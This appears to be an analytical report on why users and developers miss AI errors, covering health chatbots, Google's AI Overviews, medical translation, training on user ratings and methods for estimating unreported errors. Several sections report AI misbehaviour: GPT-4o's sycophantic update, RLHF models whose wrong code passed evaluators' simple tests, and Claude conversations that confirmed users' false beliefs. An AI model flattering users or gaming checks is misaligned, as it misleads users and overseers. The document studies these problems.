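Some users did catch mistakes. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, one user steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. Another withheld information to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were correct. Participants were also more confident in their judgements of urgency when those judgements were right, so they had some sense of how well they were doing. Yet GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and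 family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming conditions.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had retired the model used in the study and that its newer models were significantly better at answering health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Newer models might also be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out, which would prevent failures that better medical knowledge alone would not.

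### Glue on pizza and fat in a cancer diet

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have had two well-known episodes of wrong answers. Readers caught the errors in the first almost immediately, while journalists uncovered those in the second by asking specialists.

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024. About a week later, according to Quartz, users began sharing screenshots of its stranger answers, including advice to put glue on pizza and eat a rock a day. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed the answer about rocks and traced it to The Onion, a satirical newspaper. In its own account, *AI Overviews*, Google admitted that some of the answers were real and blamed them on satire, joking forum posts and misread web pages.

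Readers don't need medical training to reject advice to eat rocks. According to Google, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so almost no one had encountered one of the most famous AI errors in their own searches. Google also said that people had faked many of the screenshots, including ones about depression and smoking while pregnant. Quartz had listed an answer telling a depressed user to jump off a bridge among the viral cases, but Google says that this AI Overview never appeared. Anyone who counted errors from social media that week would have included fakes.

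*Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (The Guardian, January 2026) reported that some of Google's AI Overviews contained misleading health advice. According to Search Engine Journal, the newspaper ran health searches and showed the results to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could be really dangerous. Another overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). Android Authority reports that a third gave normal ranges for liver tests without the caveat that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity.

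These errors look like ordinary health information. A patient with pancreatic cancer has probably heard all her life that fatty food is bad for her, so advice to avoid it will sound sensible. A man who finds his liver result inside the range Google shows will stop worrying and have no reason to complain to the company.

The difference in publicity between the two episodes reflects people's willingness to report an error as well as their ability to detect it. The answers about rocks and glue spread partly because they were funny, while few people would share a slightly wrong reference range even if they noticed it. The Guardian also chose which searches to run, so its findings don't show how often health overviews are wrong. Google replied that the vast majority were factual and that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots.

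In both episodes, Google's fixes followed the reports. In 2024 it limited satire and user-written content in the overviews and made some changes to health searches. In January 2026 it removed some of the health summaries (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). But Android Authority found that the removals covered only the specific phrases people had flagged. The same mistake under a differently worded search would have stayed until someone able to recognize it happened to see it.

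In the 2024 post, Google also says it found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries with an overview. The figure covers harmful or obscene content, not wrong answers. It directly follows a remark about monitoring user feedback and outside reports. If Google calculated it from those, it leaves out any violations that nobody noticed.

### Translations that neither side can check

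People who ask for a translation usually can't read one of the two languages, so they can't compare the result with the original. Hospitals face this problem when they send patients home with written instructions. If a nurse who reads only English uses a translation program for a patient who reads only Armenian, neither of them can read both versions. The patient will notice if the translation is nonsense. But if "every two days" has become "twice a day", the instruction will look normal to her and she will take four times the intended dose.

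In a 2021 study, Breena Taira and colleagues tested how well an earlier version of Google Translate handled such instructions. They asked native speakers whether its translations of 20 phrases that emergency departments commonly use when discharging patients kept the overall meaning. The translations did so in 82.5% of the judgements, but the share varied greatly by language.

| Language | Translations that kept the meaning |
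|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% |
| Tagalog | 90% |
| Korean | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 82% |
| Farsi | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 55% |

Only a few volunteers judged each language, so the exact figures are uncertain, and translation software has improved a lot since then. In one of the Armenian translations, advice to patients to take ibuprofen for their pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile. Almost any reader would catch this error, as with the pizza glue.

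Clinicians who can't read a translation need another way to judge it. In 2023, Nikita Mehandru and colleagues tested two aids by asking physicians whether they would show patients each translation of emergency department instructions. One aid automatically estimated the translation's quality. The other, back-translation, used software to turn the translation back into English so that physicians could compare it with the original. The quality estimates helped physicians decide when to rely on a translation but often missed clinically harmful errors. Back-translation helped physicians catch more of these errors.

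Back-translation can mislead. If the English comes back as "twice a day" when the original said something else, the Armenian may be wrong, or the software may only have made a mistake translating it back. Two mistakes can also cancel out, so that a faulty translation returns as perfect English. Still, back-translation gives someone who reads only English a chance to notice an error she could not otherwise see.

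Ordinary users have the same difficulty outside hospitals. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, a 2025 study by Yimin Xiao and colleagues, tested 452 people in a public museum. Those who did not know both languages often relied too much on faulty translations because they could not evaluate them and had no alternative. Experiencing the effects of an error could make them reconsider how much to rely on later translations.

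Another 2025 study, *Should I Share this Translation?* by Dayeon Ki, Kevin Duh and Marine Carpuat, asked people who could not read a translation whether they would send it. Back-translations improved their decisions, but tables comparing answers to the same questions drawn from the original and from the translation helped most. Highlighting the suspected errors made no significant difference, perhaps because people can't tell from a highlight what is wrong with a word they can't read.

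### How the worst language can look the safest

The quality of chatbots' own health answers also varies by language. DeVerna and colleagues report that answers in other languages are substantially less accurate and less consistent than those in English. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) notes that earlier audits also found differences between languages, though most of the audits covered only a few.

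A language with more translation errors can produce fewer failure reports. Suppose a hospital translates instructions into Spanish and Armenian, with the error rates that Taira and colleagues found. Many of the staff read Spanish and happen to see some of the translations, but none read Armenian. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| | Spanish | Armenian |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
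| Error rate | 6% | 45% |
| Errors | 600 | 450 |
| Detection probability | 40% | 4% |
| Errors noticed | 240 | 18 |
| Reporting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Failure reports | 120 | 9 |
| Reports per 1,000 instructions | 12 | 9 |

Spanish looks like a much bigger problem in the raw count of error reports, partly because the hospital translates ten times as many instructions into Spanish as into Armenian. But Armenian still looks slightly safer when reports are counted per instruction, even though its translations are seven and a half times as likely to be wrong.

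The example assumes that both groups report half of the errors they notice. But an Armenian patient who notices one may have to explain it in a language she doesn't speak, perhaps through the same software, which would lower the Armenian count further. On the other hand, the worst translations may also be the easiest to catch. If most of the Armenian errors were as absurd as the missile, patients would notice many of them without help from the staff, and the ranking could be correct. This is less likely with modern systems, whose mistranslations tend to be fluent.

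### Does harm reveal the error?

Bad medical advice sometimes comes to light because the patient gets worse. DeVerna and colleagues retell the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, once he was lucid enough to explain what he had done. They never recovered the conversation, so they could not establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

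Bromide poisoning is rare, so the doctors had good reason to ask how the patient had ingested bromide. If he had given himself high blood pressure instead, they would probably have blamed his age or diet, and the case would never have reached a medical journal.

Most health advice is what economists now call a credence good, a product or service with qualities that the buyer cannot judge even after normal use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these "credence" qualities in 1973, using the removal of an appendix as their example. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so she can't tell from her recovery whether she needed the operation. A buyer can, however, find out whether a melon is sweet by eating it. Similarly, a user can see that a program has crashed, but usually can't judge advice about a headache even after following it.

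Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people to rest when their symptoms call for an urgent examination, and 20 of them have a serious condition. The other 980 get better and conclude that the advice was good. If a quarter of the 20 later blame the chatbot, five people will have noticed an error that affected a thousand. Other people will blame a chatbot for sound advice because they got worse after following it.

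Delay makes it harder to connect the harm to the answer. DeVerna and colleagues point out that someone falsely reassured by a chatbot may never link a later diagnosis to the conversation. By then they may have seen two doctors, changed their diet and forgotten what the chatbot told them. Doctors have a system for reporting suspected side effects of drugs, and a pattern may appear across many reports. No such system exists for chatbots, and even hospitals' voluntary reporting misses much of the harm to patients.

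People who don't learn the right answer also don't learn to distrust an adviser who is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five puzzles about physics, probability and similar subjects with an AI assistant. In the early rounds, the assistant argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants were told the correct answer after each round, they went along with the assistant 67% of the time if it had been reliable and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the assistant that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the reliable one.

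Findings about puzzles may not apply to symptoms, because a patient can feel whether she is getting better. But if she feels better after bad advice, that feedback is misleading and might increase her trust in the chatbot.

A doctor can supply better feedback. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 74% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after reading the advice that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain. If real patients do the same, second opinions could catch many of the errors that patients miss, much as opposing lawyers catch invented cases. But unlike an opposing lawyer, a doctor rarely sees the text that contains the error. She examines the patient, gives her own advice and has no particular reason to ask what a chatbot said.

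DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a right to retrieve their health conversations to show a clinician, and collecting reports of harm the way regulators collect reports of drug side effects. This would make it easier to record a case once somebody suspects the chatbot. It would do little to record cases where nobody does, such as when a patient's headache went away or her doctor never learned that she had asked a chatbot.

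## What happens when models are improved from user ratings

Users' reactions to wrong answers help determine which errors later models make. ChatGPT and Claude users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and Meta AI users can add a heart. Developers count these ratings to find out where a model fails, and some also train new versions on them. An error that users don't notice may therefore be missing from the count and remain after training.

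### From a click to a new model

OpenAI tests new models on prompts from conversations in which users flagged a factual error. On such prompts, OpenAI reports, individual claims by GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those by GPT-5.2. This measures progress on errors that users noticed, since conversations with only unnoticed errors never enter the test. The test may also favor the newer model. If the flagged conversations were with GPT-5.2, the test consists of prompts on which GPT-5.2 had already failed, with none chosen because GPT-5.4 failed on them.

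OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how ratings enter training. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores each answer, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. People can't rate every answer during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict how people would rate it. Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The ratings may come from users clicking a button or paid annotators choosing between two answers.

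*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart from users, and that the hearts cluster in subjects such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. It was very good at predicting whether a new version of the chatbot would receive more of them, but seemed poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Users do give hearts to factual answers they believe are correct, but these can include answers that are wrong.

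### Three rounds of removing the errors users notice

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 errors on a fixed set of questions. Users notice half of the 300 errors that are checkable and 2% of the 700 that are not. They complain about every error they notice, training removes exactly those errors, and then users ask the same questions again.

| | Checkable errors | Uncheckable errors | All errors | Complaints in the next round |
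|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 164 |
| After one round | 150 | 686 | 836 | 89 |
| After two rounds | 75 | 672 | 747 | 51 |
| After three rounds | 38 | 659 | 696 | 32 |

After three rounds, complaints have fallen by about 80% and errors by about 30%. At the start there was roughly one complaint for every six errors. A developer who assumed this ratio still held would estimate that about 195 errors remained, but the true number is 696. Uncheckable errors have risen from 70% to 95% of all errors.

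Every error that remains in this example was there from the start, and the model hasn't learned to hide errors. The example also assumes that correcting one error doesn't help correct others, which is probably too pessimistic.

### Ratings that miss errors and ratings that favour them

In the example, ratings only fail to reflect errors. If users rate a plausible wrong answer exactly as highly as a right one, training on their ratings favors neither. But if they rate the wrong answer more highly, training makes such answers more common.

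Both can happen with the same raters. For example, training on lay people's ratings of GPT-3's medical answers would have favoured its better answers over its worse ones, but also its worse answers over the doctors' replies.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of training a chatbot on the heart reactions users give its responses. They gave users one of three versions of Meta's chatbot, which differed only in how much weight the training had put on predicted hearts. The version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none, but scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as measured by a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. It also said goodbye too often. Users often put a heart on a friendly farewell, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye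 several times in a row.

With a third of that weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by about 4%, so developers can limit the damage if they measure it. Unwanted goodbyes are easy to measure, but a false claim about a drug in the same cheerful tone would be much harder to find, because someone would have to know it was false.

### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. It used two small models, both long obsolete. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For each task, human evaluators judged the models' work on 250 questions without knowing whether it was produced before or after RLHF.

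The 35 evaluators for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per answer, which is too little to read a passage of several thousand words carefully. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

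| Task and what the training rewarded | Change in share of all outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted verdicts of evaluators on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of visitors to a chatbot comparison site | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

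Evaluators accepted more of the outputs after training, but the models barely became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 for the second row.

The programming task is similar to the three-round example. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Afterwards, its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made evaluators rely more on their tests. They spent slightly longer on it than on the untrained model's code, so carelessness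 doesn't explain the result.

However, there are serious doubts about the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and especially likely to produce this kind of gaming. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial, but think the bugs alone are enough to threaten the conclusions. They also note that companies' standard RLHF relies on annotators, whose feedback is "importantly different from user feedback".

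The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about what happens when companies train their models. The figures from before training depend much less on the faulty code. Before training, people with relevant skills and a financial reason to be right accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs. A developer who removed only the errors that these evaluators caught would leave those errors in place, even if training never made a model more persuasive.

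Other evidence is consistent with Wen and colleagues' original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, it also raised the use of weasel words by about 10%, empty rhetoric by 6% and unverified claims by 4%. Vague language gives readers less to check, though it isn't necessarily false.

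### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI gave a longer, more cautious account. The update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't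 show what ratings do on their own.

The episode is better evidence about how well ratings count failures. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage suggested they liked it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

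Within days, users complained that the model had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. Over the weekend OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April.

This only partly fits the argument about competence. The experts noticed something that the ratings didn't show, but ordinary users noticed it too, and nobody needs special knowledge to recognise flattery. Perhaps users enjoy a single compliment and give it a thumbs-up, and notice the pattern only after several more or after seeing that other users get the same praise. It is hard to tell, because OpenAI's account doesn't include the ratings themselves. Users would have been less likely to discover a false statement about tax law this way, because comparing responses with other users wouldn't reveal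 the error.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination or deception even when user tests look good.

### How users rated conversations that misled them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might lead users to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, call this "disempowerment potential". For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that the neighbours are spying on him, or write a message to an ex-partner that the user sends word for word.

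Severe cases are rare. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for false beliefs in roughly one in 1,300 and for misaligned actions in one in 6,000. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones.

The researchers ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

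Ratings diverged once the advice seemed to have had an effect. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted. Some of these users wrote that they regretted it instantly, or "it wasn't me". The rate stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. A user whose ex-partner blocks him after a bad message knows that something went wrong, while one who has become convinced of a conspiracy may be grateful for the assistant's help.

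This is some of the most direct evidence that users can reward errors they don't recognise, but it has weaknesses. The researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, so the low ratings in those cases partly reflect how the cases were identified. Ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also not be typical of Claude's users.

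The effect on training may also be smaller than one would expect from the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the preference model, so on these prompts it neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

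The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that Claude improved, so users had fewer basic failures to complain about and other conversations made up more of what they rated. This also happens in the three-round example, where uncheckable errors go from 9% of complaints to 41% while becoming slightly less common. But the researchers couldn't distinguish this from changes in who uses Claude, who rates it and what they are willing to discuss.

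### Do improvements carry over to errors nobody noticed?

Training that corrects errors users report may also reduce errors they don't report, an effect the three-round example leaves out. For example, if a user complains that an assistant invented a restaurant's opening hours, training the model to look up facts instead of guessing may also stop it from inventing a drug interaction, even if no patient ever complained about one.

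The complaints would look similar whether or not it happened. The next table shows the invented example after three rounds under different assumptions. Complaints start at 164 in every row.

| What each round of training does | Errors left | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Removes only the errors that users noticed | 696 | 32 |
| Halves checkable and uncheckable errors alike | 125 | about 20 |
| Makes half of the noticed checkable errors uncheckable, and removes the other noticed errors | 824 | 34 |

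Complaints fall by 79% to 88%, while errors fall by 18% to 88%. A developer therefore needs evidence other than complaints to know how much errors have fallen.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) provides some evidence that improvements carry over to errors users don't notice. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. On high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, where users often can't check the answers, it made 52.5% fewer invented claims. If progress were confined to errors that users notice, the second figure should be much smaller than the first. However, the flagged conversations were especially difficult, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI may also have trained the model on medicine and law directly, in which case the improvement in those subjects need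 not have carried over from fixing errors that users noticed.

Progress in uncheckable subjects is not automatic, though. Kopka and colleagues found none overall in ChatGPT's judgements of medical urgency.

Developers can also train on judgements that don't depend on what users notice. Han and colleagues combined hearts with reward models for helpfulness and safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now often also train on examples generated from written principles, although human feedback remains central. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This method requires knowing which answers are correct, which is easy for a program with a full set of tests but difficult for most questions about a headache.

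AI models can do some of the judging, but they have some of the same weaknesses as people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten AI judges on wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. Telling the judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. But the conservative instruction helped one judge by 22.7 percentage points and made another slightly worse, so a developer would have to test each judge before relying on it.

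Comparing two scores can also reveal when training has gone too far. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters. For one version, a reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. Users also engaged less with that version. The developers now treat a wide gap between the two scores as a warning, though this won't reveal an error that both scores miss.

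Another proposal is to wait for more evidence before deciding whether an answer was good. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction, and lets developers count some of them against an answer. This could help with the regretted message to an ex-partner, because the user soon finds out it was a mistake. It would help less with bad medical advice, because the patient may still look satisfied for as long as the developer is likely to wait.

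## Correcting counts from the reports alone: New York's street complaints

Very different error rates can produce the same number of failure reports, as in the earlier example of people who asked health questions. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even an unlimited supply of reports would not show which combination of error rate, detection probability and reporting probability produced them.

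Cities face the same problem. New Yorkers report fallen branches, dead trees and broken pavements through 311, the city's system for non-emergency requests, and the parks department uses these reports to decide where to send inspectors. In two invented neighbourhoods, every hazard stays on the street for 14 days.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in a year | 100 | 220 |
| Chance that anyone reports a given hazard | 75% | 34% |
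| Hazards the city hears about | 75 | 75 |

The parks department sees only the bottom row. If it assigns inspectors according to the reports, it will send the same number to both neighbourhoods, although South has more than twice as many hazards.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that a city cannot tell these cases apart by counting the hazards people report, however long it counts. They also found a way to distinguish them using information many cities already keep.

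### What repeat reports add

Several people often report the same hazard. Once one report has come in, the city knows that the hazard exists, so any further reports depend on how readily people there report hazards and not on how common hazards are. The method has five steps:

1. A hazard appears at a time that nobody records.
2. While it is there, people report it independently of one another, at a constant average rate per day.
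3. The first report starts a clock. It does not count towards the rate, because every hazard the city knows about has a first report.
4. The clock stops when the city inspects the hazard or orders work on it, or after 100 days if neither has happened.
5. The reporting rate is the number of repeat reports divided by the total time on all the clocks.

Suppose the city follows 50 known hazards in North for eight days each, which makes 400 hazard-days, and receives 40 repeat reports. The reporting rate is 40 ÷ 400 = 0.1 a day. If reports arrive at random at a rate λ, the chance of at least one report within t days is

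1 − e^(−λt)

At North's rate of 0.1, a hazard has a 75% chance of being reported within 14 days. If South produces 12 repeat reports over 400 hazard-days, its rate is 0.03 and the chance is 34%. The average wait for a first report is one divided by the rate, which is 10 days in North and 33 in South.

The city can now divide the 75 known hazards in North by 75% and the 75 in South by 34% to recover the true totals of 100 and about 220. This step requires knowing how long hazards last, including unreported ones. Liu and colleagues concentrate on reporting rates and delays instead.

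The city may stop the clock sooner for hazards that have already drawn many reports, but the stopping time must not depend on reports still to come. For example, a clock that always stopped just before the second report would record no repeat reports. In a simulation with a true rate of 2, Liu and colleagues estimated a rate of about 2 with a proper stopping rule, but between 8.6 and 9 when they stopped each clock at the last report, because this cut off the quiet time that followed.

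The rate depends on both whether people notice a problem and whether they report it, so even a perfect correction of this kind would not show how much of the distortion comes from detection bias.

### Faster reports in Manhattan than in Queens

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees between June 2017 and June 2020. The parks department records which requests concern the same hazard only if it inspects that hazard, so the researchers had to drop the 37% of requests that led to no inspection. Further cleaning left 81,638 incidents. They used a regression to estimate how the reporting rate varied with the type of problem, the condition of the tree, an inspector's rating of the risk, and the location.

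| Problem | Average wait for a first report, Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111 days | 221 days |

People report the same kind of problem about twice as fast in Manhattan as in Queens, but the gap between kinds of problem is far larger. That larger gap appears within each borough, so it can't be due to differences between the residents of Manhattan and Queens. Parks inspectors suggest that most residents have trouble finding problems with tree roots because they are often underground. The difference is similar to that between a program that crashes and one with a security flaw.

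Reporting rates were also higher in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, and larger shares of white residents and college graduates. The link with density is easy to explain, since more people walk past each tree. The other associations remained after the researchers allowed for density, but they don't show why some neighbourhoods report more. An analysis of more than 900,000 requests in Chicago also found large differences between neighbourhoods, though some of the demographic patterns differed from New York's.

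Simpler measures of how readily people report hazards would have been misleading. For similar hazards, Manhattan's daily reporting rate was more than twice Brooklyn's, yet incidents in Brooklyn drew more reports on average, 1.67 each compared with 1.12 in Manhattan. Brooklyn's hazards had much longer to collect repeat reports, because the median wait for an inspection was 8.7 days there and 2.3 in Manhattan. The number of reported incidents per tree would also have misled, since it was slightly lower in areas where people reported hazards faster.

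### How far to trust the estimates

Tropical Storm Isaias made it possible to check the model's predicted reporting delays, because it damaged many trees at a known time. It hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues compared the predicted delays with the actual delays over the next ten days. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The model is therefore much better at comparing kinds of hazard and places than at estimating how long a particular branch has been lying in the road. The check covers only damage that somebody reported within ten days, so it can't show how much damage nobody reported.

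The method fails if the repeat reports come from the same person, since five calls from one resident are little evidence of whether her neighbours would call. The parks department supplied anonymised caller details, which let the researchers remove most such calls. When they also treated all anonymous callers about a hazard as the same person, the results barely changed.

The estimated reporting rates and delays depend more on another assumption, that some incidents can only ever have one report, such as a request to prune a tree for building work. The main model includes this category because more incidents had no repeat reports than a constant reporting rate would predict, and it puts about two-thirds of all incidents there. But a hazard may also have a single report because passers-by rarely report it. If the model puts too many of these hazards in the single-report category, its estimated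 reporting rates are too high and its estimated delays too short. The comparisons between places are more reliable, because they changed little when the model left this category out.

### Most AI answers have one reader

Liu and colleagues say that their method works mainly for public incidents, which different people can encounter and report, and does not easily handle private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. Most AI answers are private too. When a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, nobody else sees it. If she complains twice, we learn from the second complaint that she is annoyed, but not how likely another user would have been to notice the mistake.

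New York also struggles to measure problems indoors. Heating and hot water account for 35.9% of 311 complaints, according to *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*. The city inspects most buildings only in response to complaints, so it is less likely to find out about a heating failure that nobody reports.

A developer could try to group private errors by treating every wrong answer about eviction deadlines as one hazard that many tenants encounter. But the assistant words its answers differently each time and gets some of them right, so the developer couldn't calculate a reporting rate without knowing how many tenants received a wrong deadline, which is the number it was trying to estimate.

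Errors that nobody can recognise are a more basic obstacle. They produce no first report, so their observation period never starts, and the reporting rate is based entirely on errors that at least one person noticed. In New York, the researchers could partly address this by estimating separate rates for categories such as hazardous trees and root problems. A developer could likewise estimate separate rates for medicine and programming. But some medical errors are much more plausible than others, and conversation logs don't record how plausible an error looked to the user.

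The method is more promising when many people see the same faulty output, such as a search engine's stored AI summary for a popular query, or a translated leaflet that a hospital gives to every patient. Liu and colleagues suggest applying it to software bugs, which many users can encounter and report separately. For a search summary, the developer could count views instead of days. Suppose after the first complaint about a summary, another 100,000 people see it and 20 of them complain. The rate is one complaint per 5,000 views, so a similar error has an 86% chance of drawing a complaint within 10,000 views. If a misleading range for a liver test draws one complaint per 500,000 views, the chance is only 2%.

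The complaints must still be independent. After screenshots of Google's advice about glue on pizza spread, many people presumably searched for the answer because they had heard it was wrong. Their complaints would be poor evidence of how often an ordinary reader catches such a mistake, so the developer would have to end the measurement period when the publicity began.

*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses geography instead of repeat reports. A storm tends to flood neighbouring areas together, so if residents report flooding in all the areas around one but not in that area itself, it probably flooded too and went unreported. On New York's flood reports, this model predicted later reports more accurately than models without these features. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that an assistant makes errors at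 similar rates in related subjects or languages, and to attribute the remaining differences in complaints to how often users notice and report errors. That assumption would have been badly wrong for the hospital translations, which were far worse in Armenian than in Spanish.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Another method needs two separate lists of errors instead of repeat reports. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of the whole population. The method is called capture–recapture, and its simplest formula is

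estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

Suppose users complain about 60 errors, testers working separately find 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. The testers found half of the errors that users complained about. If they also found half of all errors, there are 100 errors in total. The two lists contain 80 different errors, so 20 are on neither list.

Epidemiologists use the method because no register of a disease includes every case. They treat hospital records, death certificates and doctors' notifications as separate samples of the cases. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* applied it to kidney injuries caused by medicines in France. A group of patients the researchers assembled included 75% of the estimated cases, while the national database of voluntary reports included only 6.1%. Complaints about AI are also voluntary,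 so a similar estimate for AI errors would be valuable.

The formula's accuracy depends on assumptions that *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out. Being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other. Researchers must be able to tell when both lists contain the same case. Every case must have the same chance of being on a given list, and the total must not change between the two counts.

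Only the last of these is easy to meet for AI errors, by using a fixed set of past conversations. Matching is difficult even for deaths. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age* adjusts for missed matches because the spelling of names and the recorded ages varied so much in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Each missed match makes the overlap look smaller and the estimated total larger. A developer would have the same trouble deciding whether two vaguely worded complaints concern the same mistake.

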